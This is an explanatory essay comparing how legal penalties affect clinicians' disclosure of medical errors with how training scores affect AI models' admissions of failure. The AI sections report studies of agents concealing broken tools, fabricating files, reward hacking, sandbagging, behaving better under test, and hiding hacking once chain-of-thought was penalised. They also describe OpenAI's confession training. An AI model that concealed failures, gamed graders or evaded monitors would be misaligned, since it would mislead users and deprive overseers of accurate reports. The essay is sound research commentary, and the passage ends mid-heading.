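The Danish figure is fairly strong evidence that fear of formal punishment is not the main reason staff don't report incidents, because the great majority still went unreported after the law had removed most of that punishment. Staff may not have trusted the protection, however. Researchers who later studied how Danish organisations followed up reports found signs that some still focused on the person involved, although the law was meant to make them look for faults in the system.

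More reports would not necessarily have made patients safer. Jensen, Christensen and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed key people for *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective* (2010). They found no evidence that the law had improved safety, despite the substantial resources spent on it. By 2016 the Danish Society for Patient Safety, which had campaigned for the law, was asking for more learning from reports and less bureaucracy.

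Danish patients have a separate right to be told about some injuries. The current statute, which Patienterstatningen provides in English as the *Danish Act on the Right to Complain and Receive Compensation*, makes those who run health services responsible for informing patients of injuries that will entitle them to compensation, and for helping them to claim where necessary. The duty begins only when the organisation becomes aware of the injury, which may depend on whether a nurse who knows about a medication error reports it.

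### Sweden's Patient Safety Act

Before 2011, Swedish authorities could give a clinician a warning or a milder reprimand for an error. The Patient Safety Act abolished both and made health care providers responsible for investigating and preventing injuries. The authorities can still put clinicians on probation or revoke their licences, and prosecutors can still bring criminal charges.

The Act also requires providers to tell patients when they have suffered an avoidable injury. According to Region Stockholm's *Patient safety* page, these patients must be told, among other things, that they can report the incident to the national inspectorate and claim from the patient insurance. As with England's duty of candour, the obligation falls on the organisation, which depends on its staff to find out what happened.

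The Act is a weak test of whether professional penalties keep clinicians quiet, because it reduced the penalty and introduced the duty at the same time, and either change could explain any greater openness after 2011. The abolished penalties had also been rare, at least in the early 1990s.

Claims did rise, from about 9,000–10,000 cases a year across Swedish insurers around 2010. *Patient claims in prosthetic hip infections*, a study of infected hip replacements, reports 16,000 for the main insurer alone in 2016. Some of these patients may have claimed because staff now had to tell them they could. But claims had been growing for other reasons, and Sweden changed the time limits for claiming in 2015. Without a yearly breakdown of why patients claimed, it is impossible to say how much the Act contributed.

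Before the Act, reviewers of nearly 2,000 hospital records judged that 8.6% of patients had suffered an avoidable injury. In 2013 and 2014, reviewers of almost 30,000 hospital stays found such an injury in about 9%. Serious injuries were considerably less common in the later review, but it used a different method. Neither figure shows whether the injured patients knew what had happened to them.

Recent Nordic surveys on disclosure are scarce. More than 180,000 staff have answered questions from Swedish health authorities about safety culture. Managers rated the culture higher than other employees did, which is a reason to be cautious about interviews with the people who run hospitals or compensation schemes.

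Åkerman's doctoral thesis at Lund University, *Personligt ansvar i en patientsäkerhetskultur* (2026), examined Swedish law, hospitals' reports of serious incidents and the inspectorate's handling of them. The law appears to distinguish acceptable errors from unacceptable ones, but Åkerman concludes that it leaves the boundary very uncertain and sometimes sends contradictory signals. Hospitals may focus on the system in one investigation and on the individual in another, and it is not clear why. A nurse deciding whether to mention the 20 mg would find it hard to predict which kind would follow.

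Åkerman also finds that the effort to promote openness and learning has gradually made it harder for patients to get justice. Patients have few ways to hold individual clinicians to account and depend largely on the goodwill and capacity of health care providers. Reducing penalties may make it easier for clinicians to tell the truth about errors, but it also leaves patients with less power to demand it.

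### Comparing the Nordic countries with the United States

Mello and colleagues report that patients file about 1,000 claims per million people each year in Sweden and about 1,330 in Denmark, compared with 200 in the United States. They conclude that the Nordic schemes create an environment more favourable to openness. The gap is striking because Nordic patients have less need for the money. Public insurance already covers most of their medical costs and lost wages, and about three-quarters of what the Swedish scheme had paid out by the end of 1991 was for pain and suffering.

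But patients may claim more often because filling in a form is much easier than suing. The claim figures can't separate this from the effect of doctors telling patients more. Mello and colleagues also mention that Nordic patients have less of a tradition of suing or of challenging doctors' authority. A Swedish patient might therefore respond more calmly than an American to the same admission, which would make disclosure less risky for the doctor even without the insurance.

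No Nordic country kept part of its health service outside its scheme for comparison, and nobody seems to have measured disclosure of errors before the schemes began. Swedish doctors, like those in New Zealand, already had little reason to fear a malpractice suit, so the insurance removed only a small legal threat.

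## How penalties in training affect what AI models admit

AI developers can train the same model twice, penalise admissions of failure in only one of the runs, and count how often each version admits a failure. They also have a full record of what the model did, so they can tell which failures it did not admit. No health service has managed such a comparison. Hardly anyone has published one for AI models, though an accident at Google nearly produced one.

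Developers train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes higher-scoring behaviour more frequent. The grader can be a person, a set of automatic checks or another language model. Many models now also work as agents, using tools such as a web browser or a file reader to carry out a task and then reporting to the user, who often sees only the report.

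### How one score can penalise an admission

Training can unintentionally penalise honesty if a single score covers both the work and the report on it. Suppose a model has to repair a program and run its tests, but the tests won't start. It could report "I could not run the tests" or "All tests pass". A grader that relies on the report will score the second higher because it describes a finished job.

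The table uses invented scores for four attempts at this task. The grader gives 1 point for a job it accepts as finished, 0.2 for an honest account of a failure, and 0 for a false claim it detects.

| Report | Score | Difference from the average of 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| "I could not run the tests" | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| "I could not run the tests" | 0.2 | −0.15 |
| "All tests pass" (the grader believes it) | 1 | +0.65 |
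| "All tests pass" (the grader checks) | 0 | −0.35 |

Many training methods compare each attempt's score with the average and make above-average attempts more common. Both admissions score below the average, so they become rarer, even though the grader gave them some credit. The two false claims average 0.5, so on balance false claims become more common.

The developer could deduct points for false claims that the grader catches. If the grader accepts half of them, a deduction of more than 0.6 points makes the admission the better choice. If it accepts nine in ten, the deduction must exceed 7 points. As with England's duty of candour, a penalty for concealment has little effect when concealment is hard to detect.

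OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how combining correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' preferences and other criteria into a score for each answer can push a model towards behaviour that nobody wanted. For example, OpenAI's research on hallucinations found datasets on which a model scores better by guessing confidently than by admitting that it doesn't know. Models also learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. A model that admits in its answer to taking a shortcut may lose the points the shortcut earned.

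### Agents that conceal failed tasks

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested whether AI agents conceal their failures. They gave eleven models 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics. The tasks involved ordinary steps like reading a file or downloading a document, but the researchers made each task impossible to complete as instructed. None of the instructions encouraged the agents to lie. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, judged whether each final answer mentioned the problem.

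| What was wrong | Lowest rate of concealment | Highest rate of concealment |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files was broken | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file did not contain the answer | 55% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (Kimi K2) |
| The file would not open, but one with a similar name would | 2.5% (Llama 3.1) | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| There was no tool for downloading the file | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |
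| The file did not exist online | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

Each type seems to have had only 40 tasks, so a gap of ten percentage points between two models could be due to chance. But the overall rates of concealment are high. When the file reader was broken, agents concealed the problem in 62.5% of tasks on average.

Some agents also made up the file they were supposed to download, saved it under the requested name and analysed it as if it were real. DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus did this in 70% of tasks where the file did not exist. Guo and colleagues counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the file was synthetic. GPT-5 often made up files too, but it labelled them as synthetic.

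Guo and colleagues call it deception when an agent's report implies a success that the record of its actions does not support. The definition does not require intent to deceive, so it would include an agent that was merely confused. In many cases, though, the agent's own log showed that it lacked the information. One agent searching for the dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, logged "Dose found: None" and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

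The researchers next changed the instructions for three of the models that had concealed the most. The table shows how often each concealed the problem. The first two rows and the last two come from different sets of tasks.

| Instructions | DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in a fixed format | 87.5% | 95% | 87.5% |
| Answer in any format | 47.5% | 72.5% | 52.5% |
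| Nothing about reporting problems | 63.8% | 83.3% | 77.5% |
| Do not guess, and report any problems | 25% | 50% | 30% |

An agent that must answer in a fixed format, such as a choice between four options, has to break that instruction to admit "I could not open the file". Companies often require fixed formats because other software can use the output more easily, so they may be suppressing bad news without knowing it. Explicitly asking the three models to report problems helped a great deal, but they still concealed between a quarter and a half of them.

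Guo and colleagues suspect that agents leave out failures because training rewards answers more for looking helpful and complete than for being grounded in what the agent found. They also think that agents treat a tool's error message as a minor glitch because their training put little weight on such messages. The single-score problem would fit the first explanation. But they did not train any models, so the benchmark cannot test either explanation. An agent might also leave out a failure because its training included few examples of good failure reports.

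GPT-5 offers limited evidence about the effect of training. OpenAI had trained it to be less deceptive, and Guo and colleagues think this explains why it did so well when the file did not exist. But the same model concealed a missing download tool in 72.5% of tasks and a broken file reader in 62.5%. If the training produced the good result, it did not carry over well to quite similar situations.

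### Omissions by newer models

Developers have since replaced most of these models, but the problem persists. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol in November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, they scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most tests of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, which is consistent with what Guo and colleagues found.

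OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report on the two models, has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to the report's summary, as relayed in Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the models are more likely to omit "known obstacles" from reports on their work. The word "known" suggests that the models did not simply overlook the obstacles.

According to the summary, GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. A model that behaves better when tested might leave out more in ordinary use. Mowshowitz expects such tests to become more misleading over time, so he treats even an unchanged score as a sign of decline.

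A penalty on admissions could have caused the extra omissions, but so could many other differences between the new model and its predecessor. To isolate the penalty's effect, a developer would have to compare training runs that differed only in the penalty.

### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers monitor it for signs of misbehavior. A model that is about to hack its tests often writes that it plans to.

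*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a small training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts ("hacking") accidentally covered the model's written reasoning. The model could avoid the penalty either by hacking less or by writing less about hacking. Wording related to hacking fell by 61%, while signs of actual hacking rose by 26%. The share of hacking that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of hacking held steady.

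Hacking rose as talk about it fell, which suggests that the penalty did not work as a deterrent. The developers would have seen far fewer warnings from a model that was cheating more. For every 100 hacks before the penalty, about 11 went unmentioned. Afterwards, there would have been about 126 hacks, with about 46 unmentioned. On that calculation, the number of hacks the model mentioned fell only from 89 to 80, so the 61% drop in talk about hacking must include other remarks, perhaps about shortcuts that the model considered but did not take.

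The comparison run makes this much better evidence than the two sets of tests on finished models. Without it, the drop in mentions could have been a normal effect of training. The rise in hacking is harder to attribute to the penalty, since models often find more shortcuts the longer they train.

Even so, this was one small run, and the penalty applied to the model's reasoning, which it writes to solve a task rather than to inform a user. The result shows that penalising open mentions of hacking can make a model mention hacking less while hacking just as much or more, but not that the model would have denied the hacking if asked. Google cites the run as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

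### OpenAI's confessions

OpenAI has tried to remove the penalty by scoring the admission separately. After the model has answered the user, a further message instructs it to write a confession, which has three parts:

- a list of the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed
- an assessment of whether it followed each of them
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls along the way

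A separate language model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score doesn't affect the score for the main answer. A model that hacked a test therefore keeps any points the hack earned and gets more for admitting it. OpenAI compares this to a religious confessional, because nothing the model confesses counts against it in training.

The judge assesses whether the confession is complete and supported by the evidence, which does not require knowing the truth about the main answer. Developers can therefore add confessions to all of a model's ordinary training tasks, not only to special exercises in honesty. If they could always tell when a model had broken a rule, they could penalise the violation directly and would not need confessions.

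OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke its instructions and did not confess in 4.4% of cases. OpenAI's wording suggests that this is a share of all responses, not just the bad ones, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model misbehaved. If the model broke its instructions in 80% of responses, it confessed to nearly 95% of its violations, but if it broke them in only 20%, it confessed to 78%.

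OpenAI attributes almost all of the missing confessions to confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model had not realised that it had made a mistake. Confessions also worked when the model answered without writing out any reasoning, so they could still be useful if future models reason in ways that people can't read.

OpenAI describes confessions as a tool for monitoring and diagnosis, and they do not stop a model from misbehaving. The company calls the work a proof of concept that used relatively little computing power and data.

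### When an honest confession pays

The judge of the confession can make mistakes, just like the grader of the main answer. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a hard programming task to argue that a model still wouldn't learn to fool both. If the model tries to solve the task properly, its program has a 10% chance of passing the tests. If it hacks the tests, it has a 50% chance of getting away with it, so a model that maximises its score will hack.

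Suppose that when the model writes its confession, a false denial also fools the judge half the time. An honest confession then earns more if the judge confirms it more than half the time. That should be easy, because the model can point to the line of code that rigged the test. The table compares the two ways of scoring, assuming that the judge confirms an honest confession 70% of the time and that, under a single score, a hack earns nothing once the model admits to it.

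| What the model does after hacking | Chance of full marks under a single score | Chance of full marks for a separate confession |
|---|---|---|
| Denies it | 50% | 50% |
| Admits it | 0% | 70% |

The confession does not affect the score for the program, so the hack brings the same reward as before. The model therefore gets the most reward by hacking and then admitting it.

Barak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that a judge will usually confirm an honest confession. A model that deliberately did something wrong can supply evidence of it, and a judge can check one specific admission more easily than search a whole answer for anything wrong. On this view, the most blatant misbehaviour should be the easiest to confess convincingly.

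### Training with a weak judge

OpenAI tested this idea by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter from a famous chef trying a new sport, in sentences that alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. In the published English text, the third sentence has 20 words but is labeled "(12)".

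The judge often accepted such labels, and it caught fewer violations as training went on. But the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every violation. This happened even though the same weak judge scored the confessions, so the model could have learned to repeat the false word counts in them. In the chef example, the model confessed that it had annotated the sentences but had not met the word counts.

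The model does not seem to have reached nearly 100% by confessing to a violation every time. When it had followed the instructions, its confessions were also accurate, more so than the judge's verdicts on the answers.

This is the best evidence that a separate score can keep admissions honest while the main answers get worse. But a wrong word count is a simple failing that even a weak judge can recognise once the model points it out. The experiment also lacked a comparison run in which the model learned the same trick without confession training, so the confessions might have been accurate without that training.

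### Before and after training

In January 2026, Barak and colleagues reported how a newer and somewhat improved round of training had changed the model's confessions. They used tests that differed from the training tasks, each with its own definition of bad behaviour. A separate judge sorted the confessions into five groups:

- those that admitted the bad behaviour and accepted that it broke an instruction
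- those that mentioned it without accepting this
- those that were unsure whether it had happened
- those that did not discuss it
- those that denied it

Training made the model significantly more likely to admit that it had broken an instruction, where before it might have said it was unsure. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well, because its confessions already mostly claimed good behaviour correctly or did not mention bad behaviour.

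The results varied between tests, and on one of them the confessions appeared to get worse. That test looked at sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly. The model learned that its developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%, which gave it a reason to get answers wrong. After training, it was less likely to confess fully. The researchers read the failed confessions and found that most were borderline. The model admitted to submitting wrong answers but did not explain that it had done so to stay under the limit.

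Critics found this more worrying than the researchers did, because a wrong answer with no stated motive looks like an ordinary mistake, which makes the motive the most important part of the confession. They also feared that training could make models better at confessing to reward hacks but worse at revealing other misbehaviour. OpenAI's researchers replied that confessions currently reveal what a model did better than why it did it. Establishing the reason usually requires rerunning the task without the suspected motive to see whether the behaviour changes. The researchers agreed that the decline needed more study before OpenAI deployed the method.

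Developers can also look for problems by reading the model's reasoning instead of asking for a confession. Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the confession, the written reasoning or both, and tested how well it could detect, for example, whether a hint had influenced the model's answer. The monitor often did worse with confessions than with the reasoning, though confessions sometimes helped. Because a confession has a rigid structure, it may reveal little about problems the developers did not think to ask about. Written reasoning can reveal such problems, but as the Google run showed, it is useful only while nothing in training discourages the model from writing them down.

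### What the judge cannot check

Critics also object that a judge can only reward the admission of something it can recognise. Suppose a model has tampered with the measurements very subtly. If it says nothing, the judge has a 0.1% chance of noticing. If it explains the tampering, there is a 5% chance that the judge will not understand and will mark the confession as inaccurate. The model would then get full marks 99.9% of the time by staying silent but only 95% of the time by confessing, so training would teach it to confess to a few small faults and leave out the big one.

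Several changes to the scoring could help, at least on these figures:

| Change | What it would take for honesty to pay |
|---|---|
| A deduction for tampering that the model leaves out | More than 49 times the maximum score |
| A bonus for admitting to the tampering | More than about 5% of the maximum score |
| A judge that notices more | A chance of more than 5% that it notices the tampering |

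The bonus looks like the least demanding option, but how large it must be depends on how well the judge understands the confession. If the judge could follow the explanation only 20% of the time, the bonus would have to be about four times the maximum score. Scoring the confession separately should keep a large bonus from encouraging the model to misbehave so that it has something to confess, because points for the confession do not count towards the answer in which it misbehaved.

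OpenAI's researchers say they are working on stronger judges, with more computing time than the model they assess, and on heavy penalties for any tampering the model fails to report. They also argue that a model can seldom predict with certainty what will go undetected, and that an admission backed by evidence is safer. Their argument is convincing for obvious hacks but weaker for a very capable model that can accurately predict the judge's blind spots.

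Another suggestion is for developers to plant opportunities to cheat. The judge could then reward confessions to cheating that it would not have found on its own, and the model might learn to confess in other tasks too. But a capable model might recognise the planted cases and be honest only about those.

Confessions earn no score after training ends, so a model that could tell it was no longer in training would have nothing to gain by confessing. OpenAI's researchers hope to make honesty in confessions a reflex that persists anyway. They concede that a model with this reflex might try to manipulate itself into an inaccurate confession, and that they do not yet know how to prevent this.

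### Whether the training teaches honesty

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, accepts that OpenAI's training improved the confessions but doubts that it made the model more honest. He argues that such training teaches honesty only when the model would otherwise have lied. A model that already answers "elephants" when asked whether mice or elephants are larger will not become more truthful by practising that answer.

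Marks cites an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a model to lie in half of its first answers and always admit it when asked. This made the model more honest on other tests. The effect almost vanished when they trained only the honest replies, because the model had been giving those from the start. Marks's group trained models on true accounts of their own deception, and the average honesty rate across five settings rose from 27% to 52%. In three of those settings, the researchers had previously trained the models to lie.

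OpenAI's model, GPT-5 Thinking, may have had little dishonesty to correct. OpenAI's researchers agree that it confessed quite well before any confession training. At Marks's suggestion, they also examined its mistaken confessions from before the training and found no intentional omissions. Marks therefore thinks the training probably made the confessions more thorough, which he considers useful but different from teaching a model to admit something it would have hidden.

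The finding also limits how much a single score can explain. GPT-5 Thinking had already been through ordinary reinforcement learning, which may have accidentally penalised admissions, and it still confessed to most of its misbehaviour when asked directly. Yet in tests by Guo and colleagues, GPT-5 often failed to mention a broken tool in its report. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but ordinary training may teach models to leave failures out of their reports without teaching them to deny those failures when asked.

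Marks has doubts about the separate channel as well. His group tried to create a marked section of a model's output that would always be honest, whatever the model wrote elsewhere. They trained this section only on honest answers, and in some versions they gave it a distinctive style or trained the model to lie outside it. None of these versions worked better than training the model to be more honest in general. The supposedly honest section contained the same lies as the ordinary answers. Marks still expects someone to make the idea work, since models' written reasoning already reveals things that their answers conceal.

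Gabriel Wu, one of the OpenAI researchers, replied that the improvement is unlikely to come from the model learning the quirks of its judge, because the judge used in the tests had different instructions. The training judge rated the accuracy of the whole confession, while the test judge decided whether it described a particular kind of bad behaviour. Wu acknowledged that the training judge tended to prefer longer confessions, which might mention bad behaviour more often because they cover more. False confessions did increase slightly on some tests, which fits that explanation.

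Wu thinks the experiment with the weak judge is a better answer to Marks. Nobody trained that model to lie. It started giving false word counts on its own, as a model might in any ordinary training run, and it still learned to confess to them. Wu argues that even if the training only made the model look harder for its own mistakes, that is close to honesty for most purposes.

Wu and Marks disagree about what would happen in a comparison that has not been run, where the model learns to hack but gets no confession training. Wu expected its confessions to be significantly less accurate. Marks thought they might even improve, because in unpublished experiments he had not seen models become more likely to hide their hacks when asked about them. OpenAI's researchers said they would consider running the comparison but could not promise to, because it would be technically cumbersome.

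## How far the comparison between clinicians and AI models holds

Clinicians and AI models may both hide failures when admitting them is penalized. But the penalties work so differently that most findings about clinicians don't apply well to AI training. The point that applies best to both is that hiding a failure is advantageous when nobody can check.

### Expecting a penalty and being trained by one

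A lawsuit can keep a doctor quiet only if the doctor expects it. In *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of law enforcement, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out that people respond to the penalty they perceive, which may differ from the real one.

Training makes low-scoring behaviour rarer even if the model has no information about how the grader works. Because this effect doesn't depend on the model's expectations, there is no mistaken fear to correct, and surveys of what doctors fear don't help predict what training will do. The nearest medical equivalent is a doctor who has already been sued. Such doctors were no less inclined to disclose errors in Kaldjian's survey, although one lawsuit is comparable to only a very small amount of training.

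Training can also weaken the incentive to admit errors without reliably reducing admissions. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, trained a small language model twenty times on an arithmetic puzzle that involved combining four numbers to reach a target. The model had first learned from examples to report when it had failed. The scoring then rewarded only success, so admitting a wrong answer did not raise the score.

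The scoring still worked against admissions, because training makes everything in a low-scoring attempt less likely, including any admission of failure. Feng and colleagues found this effect in all 517 groups of attempts that mixed successes and failures. Yet admissions became rarer in only ten of the twenty runs and more common in the other ten. The finished models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted anywhere from 26% to 90% of their failures.

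One possible reason is that the side effect also applied to failed attempts that ended in silence, so silence had no clear advantage. A grader that rewards a false claim more than an admission should push a model more strongly toward false claims.

### Rare penalties and constant ones

Most errors never lead to a claim, and the paid claims that Ho and Liu studied took almost four years on average to resolve. In training, a model gets a score for every attempt. The weak link between lawsuits and openness in the physician surveys therefore doesn't show that a training penalty would have only a weak effect on a model's openness.

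But constant scoring does not keep every behaviour steady. Feng and colleagues saved one model halfway through training and continued training from that point ten times, changing only the random choices in its later attempts. The ten versions ended up admitting between 11% and 88% of their failures.

The same thing happened with a phrase unrelated to failure. When the examples included "Thanks for the question" at random, the finished models used it between 0% and 90% of the time. When the examples tied it to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 models followed the rule perfectly, although the scoring ignored the phrase in both cases. A clear rule about when to admit a failure might have a similar effect.

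Feng and colleagues also tried penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on failed attempts. In a larger model, this raised the average rate of admission from 32% to 80%, and the model solved slightly more puzzles. In the small model, the average rate hardly changed and the share of puzzles solved fell by 6 percentage points, but the runs became much more alike.

A doctor who has hidden errors for years can start telling patients as soon as the law changes, but once a model has completely stopped admitting failures, a grader has no admissions to reward. In programming tasks, Feng and colleagues found that reward alone could not bring back accurate failure reports once they had disappeared from the model's attempts. A developer who noticed this late would probably have to teach the model from examples again to report its failures.

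### What each reform protects

| Reform | What it protects | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| Full apology law | The words of an apology or admission, in court | The lawsuit and all other evidence |
| No-fault compensation in New Zealand | The clinician, from nearly all suits for compensation | Complaints and discipline |
| Confession score | The admission, which earns its own score | The score for the main answer |

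Feng and colleagues tried rough equivalents of the first two. To imitate an apology law, they shielded the words of the admission from the blame for a failed attempt. In a pilot with three pairs of runs, this raised the rate of admission by 19 percentage points. Three larger experiments, with 15 or 20 pairs each, found no clear change. The results of one were compatible with anything from a 6-point fall to a 15-point rise, so a moderate effect remains possible. This is still better evidence than anyone has on the effect of apology laws, because the researchers counted the admissions.

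Removing the penalty for failure altogether is closer to no-fault compensation. Doing so did not make the runs more alike, and the share of puzzles solved fell by about 6 percentage points. The model probably learned less because the scoring no longer discouraged its wrong attempts, so the drop doesn't mean that it became careless.

A confession score rewards the admission, which neither medical reform does. A confession also goes to the developer rather than the user, so it resembles an incident report more than disclosure to a patient. Denmark protected staff who filed such reports, and most incidents still went unreported. But the Danish law only removed a penalty, so its results are a poor guide to the effect of a reward.

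The separation between the confession and the main answer is also incomplete. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that the model also uses for its ordinary work, so it could make the model worse at its tasks. The paper suggests training honesty into an add-on instead, which is switched off while the model does the task. Barak and colleagues think sharing the weights may help, because a confessing model can draw on the internal processing behind its answer, including parts it never wrote down. They have not yet measured how much this helps.

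### What the listener can check

The comparison works best when the listener can't see what happened. A patient who slept through the afternoon can't discover that the dose was 20 mg, just as a grader that reads only the final report can't discover that the tests never ran. In both cases, better checking reduces the incentive to stay silent. Physicians were more willing to mention an error that the patient would probably notice, and training a model with a grader that catches only obvious failures would probably produce a similar pattern.

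The inference holds only if the speaker knows about the failure. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) tested AI agents whose tools had stopped working. Agents that were told about the failure reported it honestly, and most of the made-up values came from agents that had to detect it themselves. Clearer error messages might therefore reduce fabrication more than a change in scoring would. Clinicians, too, can fail to disclose an error because they never recognised it.

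However, knowing about a failure isn't always enough to make a model admit it. When Feng and colleagues inserted a message stating that the model's answer was wrong, the model did not consistently admit failure more often. Giving it the first words of an admission raised the rate by 14 to 17 points. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) tested six models on 100 tasks that had already failed, and found far fewer false claims of success when the models had to follow a structured reporting policy. Some clinicians say they never learned how to disclose an error, so a script might help them too, though for different reasons.

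### Whether leniency makes people careless

Hospitals and AI developers share a design problem. If people who admit failures get off lightly, they may take less trouble to avoid them.

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that this need not happen. Suppose an authority examines people with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s* on any offender it finds. It also offers a smaller sanction, *r*, to offenders who report themselves. Someone who cares only about the expected sanction will report if

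*r* ≤ *p* × *s*.

If the authority sets *r* equal to *p* × *s*, the expected penalty for the offence does not change, so people have as much reason to avoid it as before. The authority also saves money because it no longer has to examine those who come forward.

In an example from an essay by Polinsky and Shavell on FindLaw, an offender faces a $1,000 fine and a 10% chance of detection, and so expects to pay $100 by staying silent. A $95 fine for self-reporting is low enough to bring the offender forward, and it reduces the expected fine by only $5.

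Kaplow and Shavell's result also covers accidents, such as a spill at a firm that took precautions, and medical errors are accidents of this kind. The invented clinician from earlier expected to lose 3 by staying silent (a 2% chance of losing 150) and 6 by disclosing. Cutting the loss from disclosure to just under 3 would lead this clinician to tell the patient. It would barely reduce their reason to be careful, because they had planned to avoid the loss of 6 by hiding any error. They expected an error to lose them 3 before the change, and would lose nearly 3 after it.

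The result is less simple when some errors are easier to discover than others. In the table, the penalty for silence about an error that is discovered remains 150, while the loss from disclosing an error falls from 6 to 3 for everyone.

| Who could reveal the error | Chance of discovery | Expected loss from silence | What the clinician does | Change in the cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
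| Several colleagues | 20% | 30 | Discloses, as before the cut | Falls from 6 to 3 |
| Someone who checks the drug records | 2% | 3 | Discloses | None |
| Nobody but the clinician | 0.2% | 0.3 | Stays silent | None |

Reducing the penalty by the same amount for every disclosed error is too generous for errors that colleagues saw, which the clinician would have disclosed anyway, and not generous enough for errors that nobody saw. Kaplow and Shavell recommend a large reduction for people who confess when the police have little evidence, and a small one once the evidence is substantial. A hospital could similarly be most lenient with staff who come forward before anyone has asked.

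Leniency can also limit the harm itself. Polinsky and Shavell mention that early notice of an oil spill may help contain it. A nurse who immediately admits to the double dose gives the doctors a chance to start treatment before the patient's breathing slows dangerously.

Kaplow and Shavell offer three explanations for why people stay silent in practice. The discount may be too small, people may underestimate the risk or not know they have done anything wrong, or they may know that detection is unlikely in their case. All three could apply to clinicians.

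Their model fits AI training better than malpractice because it assumes that one authority sets both sanctions. A developer can set every score in training, but the cost of a malpractice suit depends on the patient, the lawyers and the court. The patient may also need compensation, which a discount for honest doctors should not take away. Even where one authority sets both sanctions, a discount as small as $5 in $100 works only on someone who calculates exactly. Clinicians misjudge their risks by more than that, and in training such a small difference might be lost among the random variations that Feng and colleagues found.

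### Damage caps and patient safety

Whether legal penalties make doctors more careful is uncertain. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black studied five US states that capped damages for pain and suffering, which the online law journal Jotwell lists as Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas. Public Citizen's *The relationship between medical-malpractice caps, patient safety, and tort law's ability* explains that they compared these states with others that did not adopt caps at the time. They found that hospitals had higher rates of preventable adverse events after the caps, according to AHRQ's *The deterrent effect of tort law* (2022).

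Medical Xpress (2022) quotes an estimate, apparently from the same research, that these events increased by 16%. According to Relias Media, injuries rose but deaths did not. One explanation is that hospitals spent less on safety once lawsuits became cheaper.

Alternatively, staff may have become more willing to record complications. The researchers took their safety indicators from hospitals' own records, so if caps made staff less afraid to write things down, the recorded rate would rise even if patients were no worse off. Deaths are harder to leave out of the records, which would fit with the finding that they didn't rise. This is speculation, but it shows why it matters to count errors separately from admissions of error.

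NBER's *Medical Malpractice Laws and Health Care Quality* (2014), however, describes research by Michael Frakes and Anupam Jena, who found that caps on damages did not seem to affect the quality of care. Quality scores were higher in states that had stopped judging doctors by local custom and adopted a national standard. The legal standard of care may therefore matter more than the size of damages.

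Andrew cites research that found no evidence that patients are less safe in New Zealand than in countries where they can sue. This is only mildly reassuring, because health systems differ in so many ways that a moderate effect of lawsuits on safety would be hard to detect by comparing countries. New Zealand patients also rarely sued before 1974, so abolishing lawsuits removed little deterrence. The American caps are a better test of what happens when a real threat gets smaller.

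Neither damages caps nor no-fault compensation tests leniency towards people who admit errors, because both protect doctors who hid an error as well as those who disclosed it. Kaplow and Shavell's discount goes only to those who come forward. If Zabinski and Black are right, weakening the penalty for everyone makes care less safe, which is a reason to prefer a discount that depends on disclosure.

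### Reporting misconduct and preventing it

OpenAI's confession method follows that principle and goes further. Barak and colleagues compare it to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and keep what it gained from the misconduct. Confessing does not change the score for the main answer, so the method should not weaken whatever deterrence the ordinary grader provides.

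Removing the penalty for confessing doesn't add any deterrence either. A model could confess to every hack and go on hacking just as often. To reduce the hacking, the developer has to act on the confessions, for example by repairing the tests that the model exploited. Deducting points from the answers that a model confessed to hacking would be simpler, but it would bring back the penalty for confessing.

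A developer can safely penalise hacks that it detects in other ways. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which the training process deducted 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 points for each hack it detected. Larger penalties led to less hacking, even on programming tests that were not part of the training. The rate fell from 38% to 15% on one set of tests and from 14% to 3% on another. This deterrence depended on being able to tell which answers were hacks.

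### Varying the penalty alone

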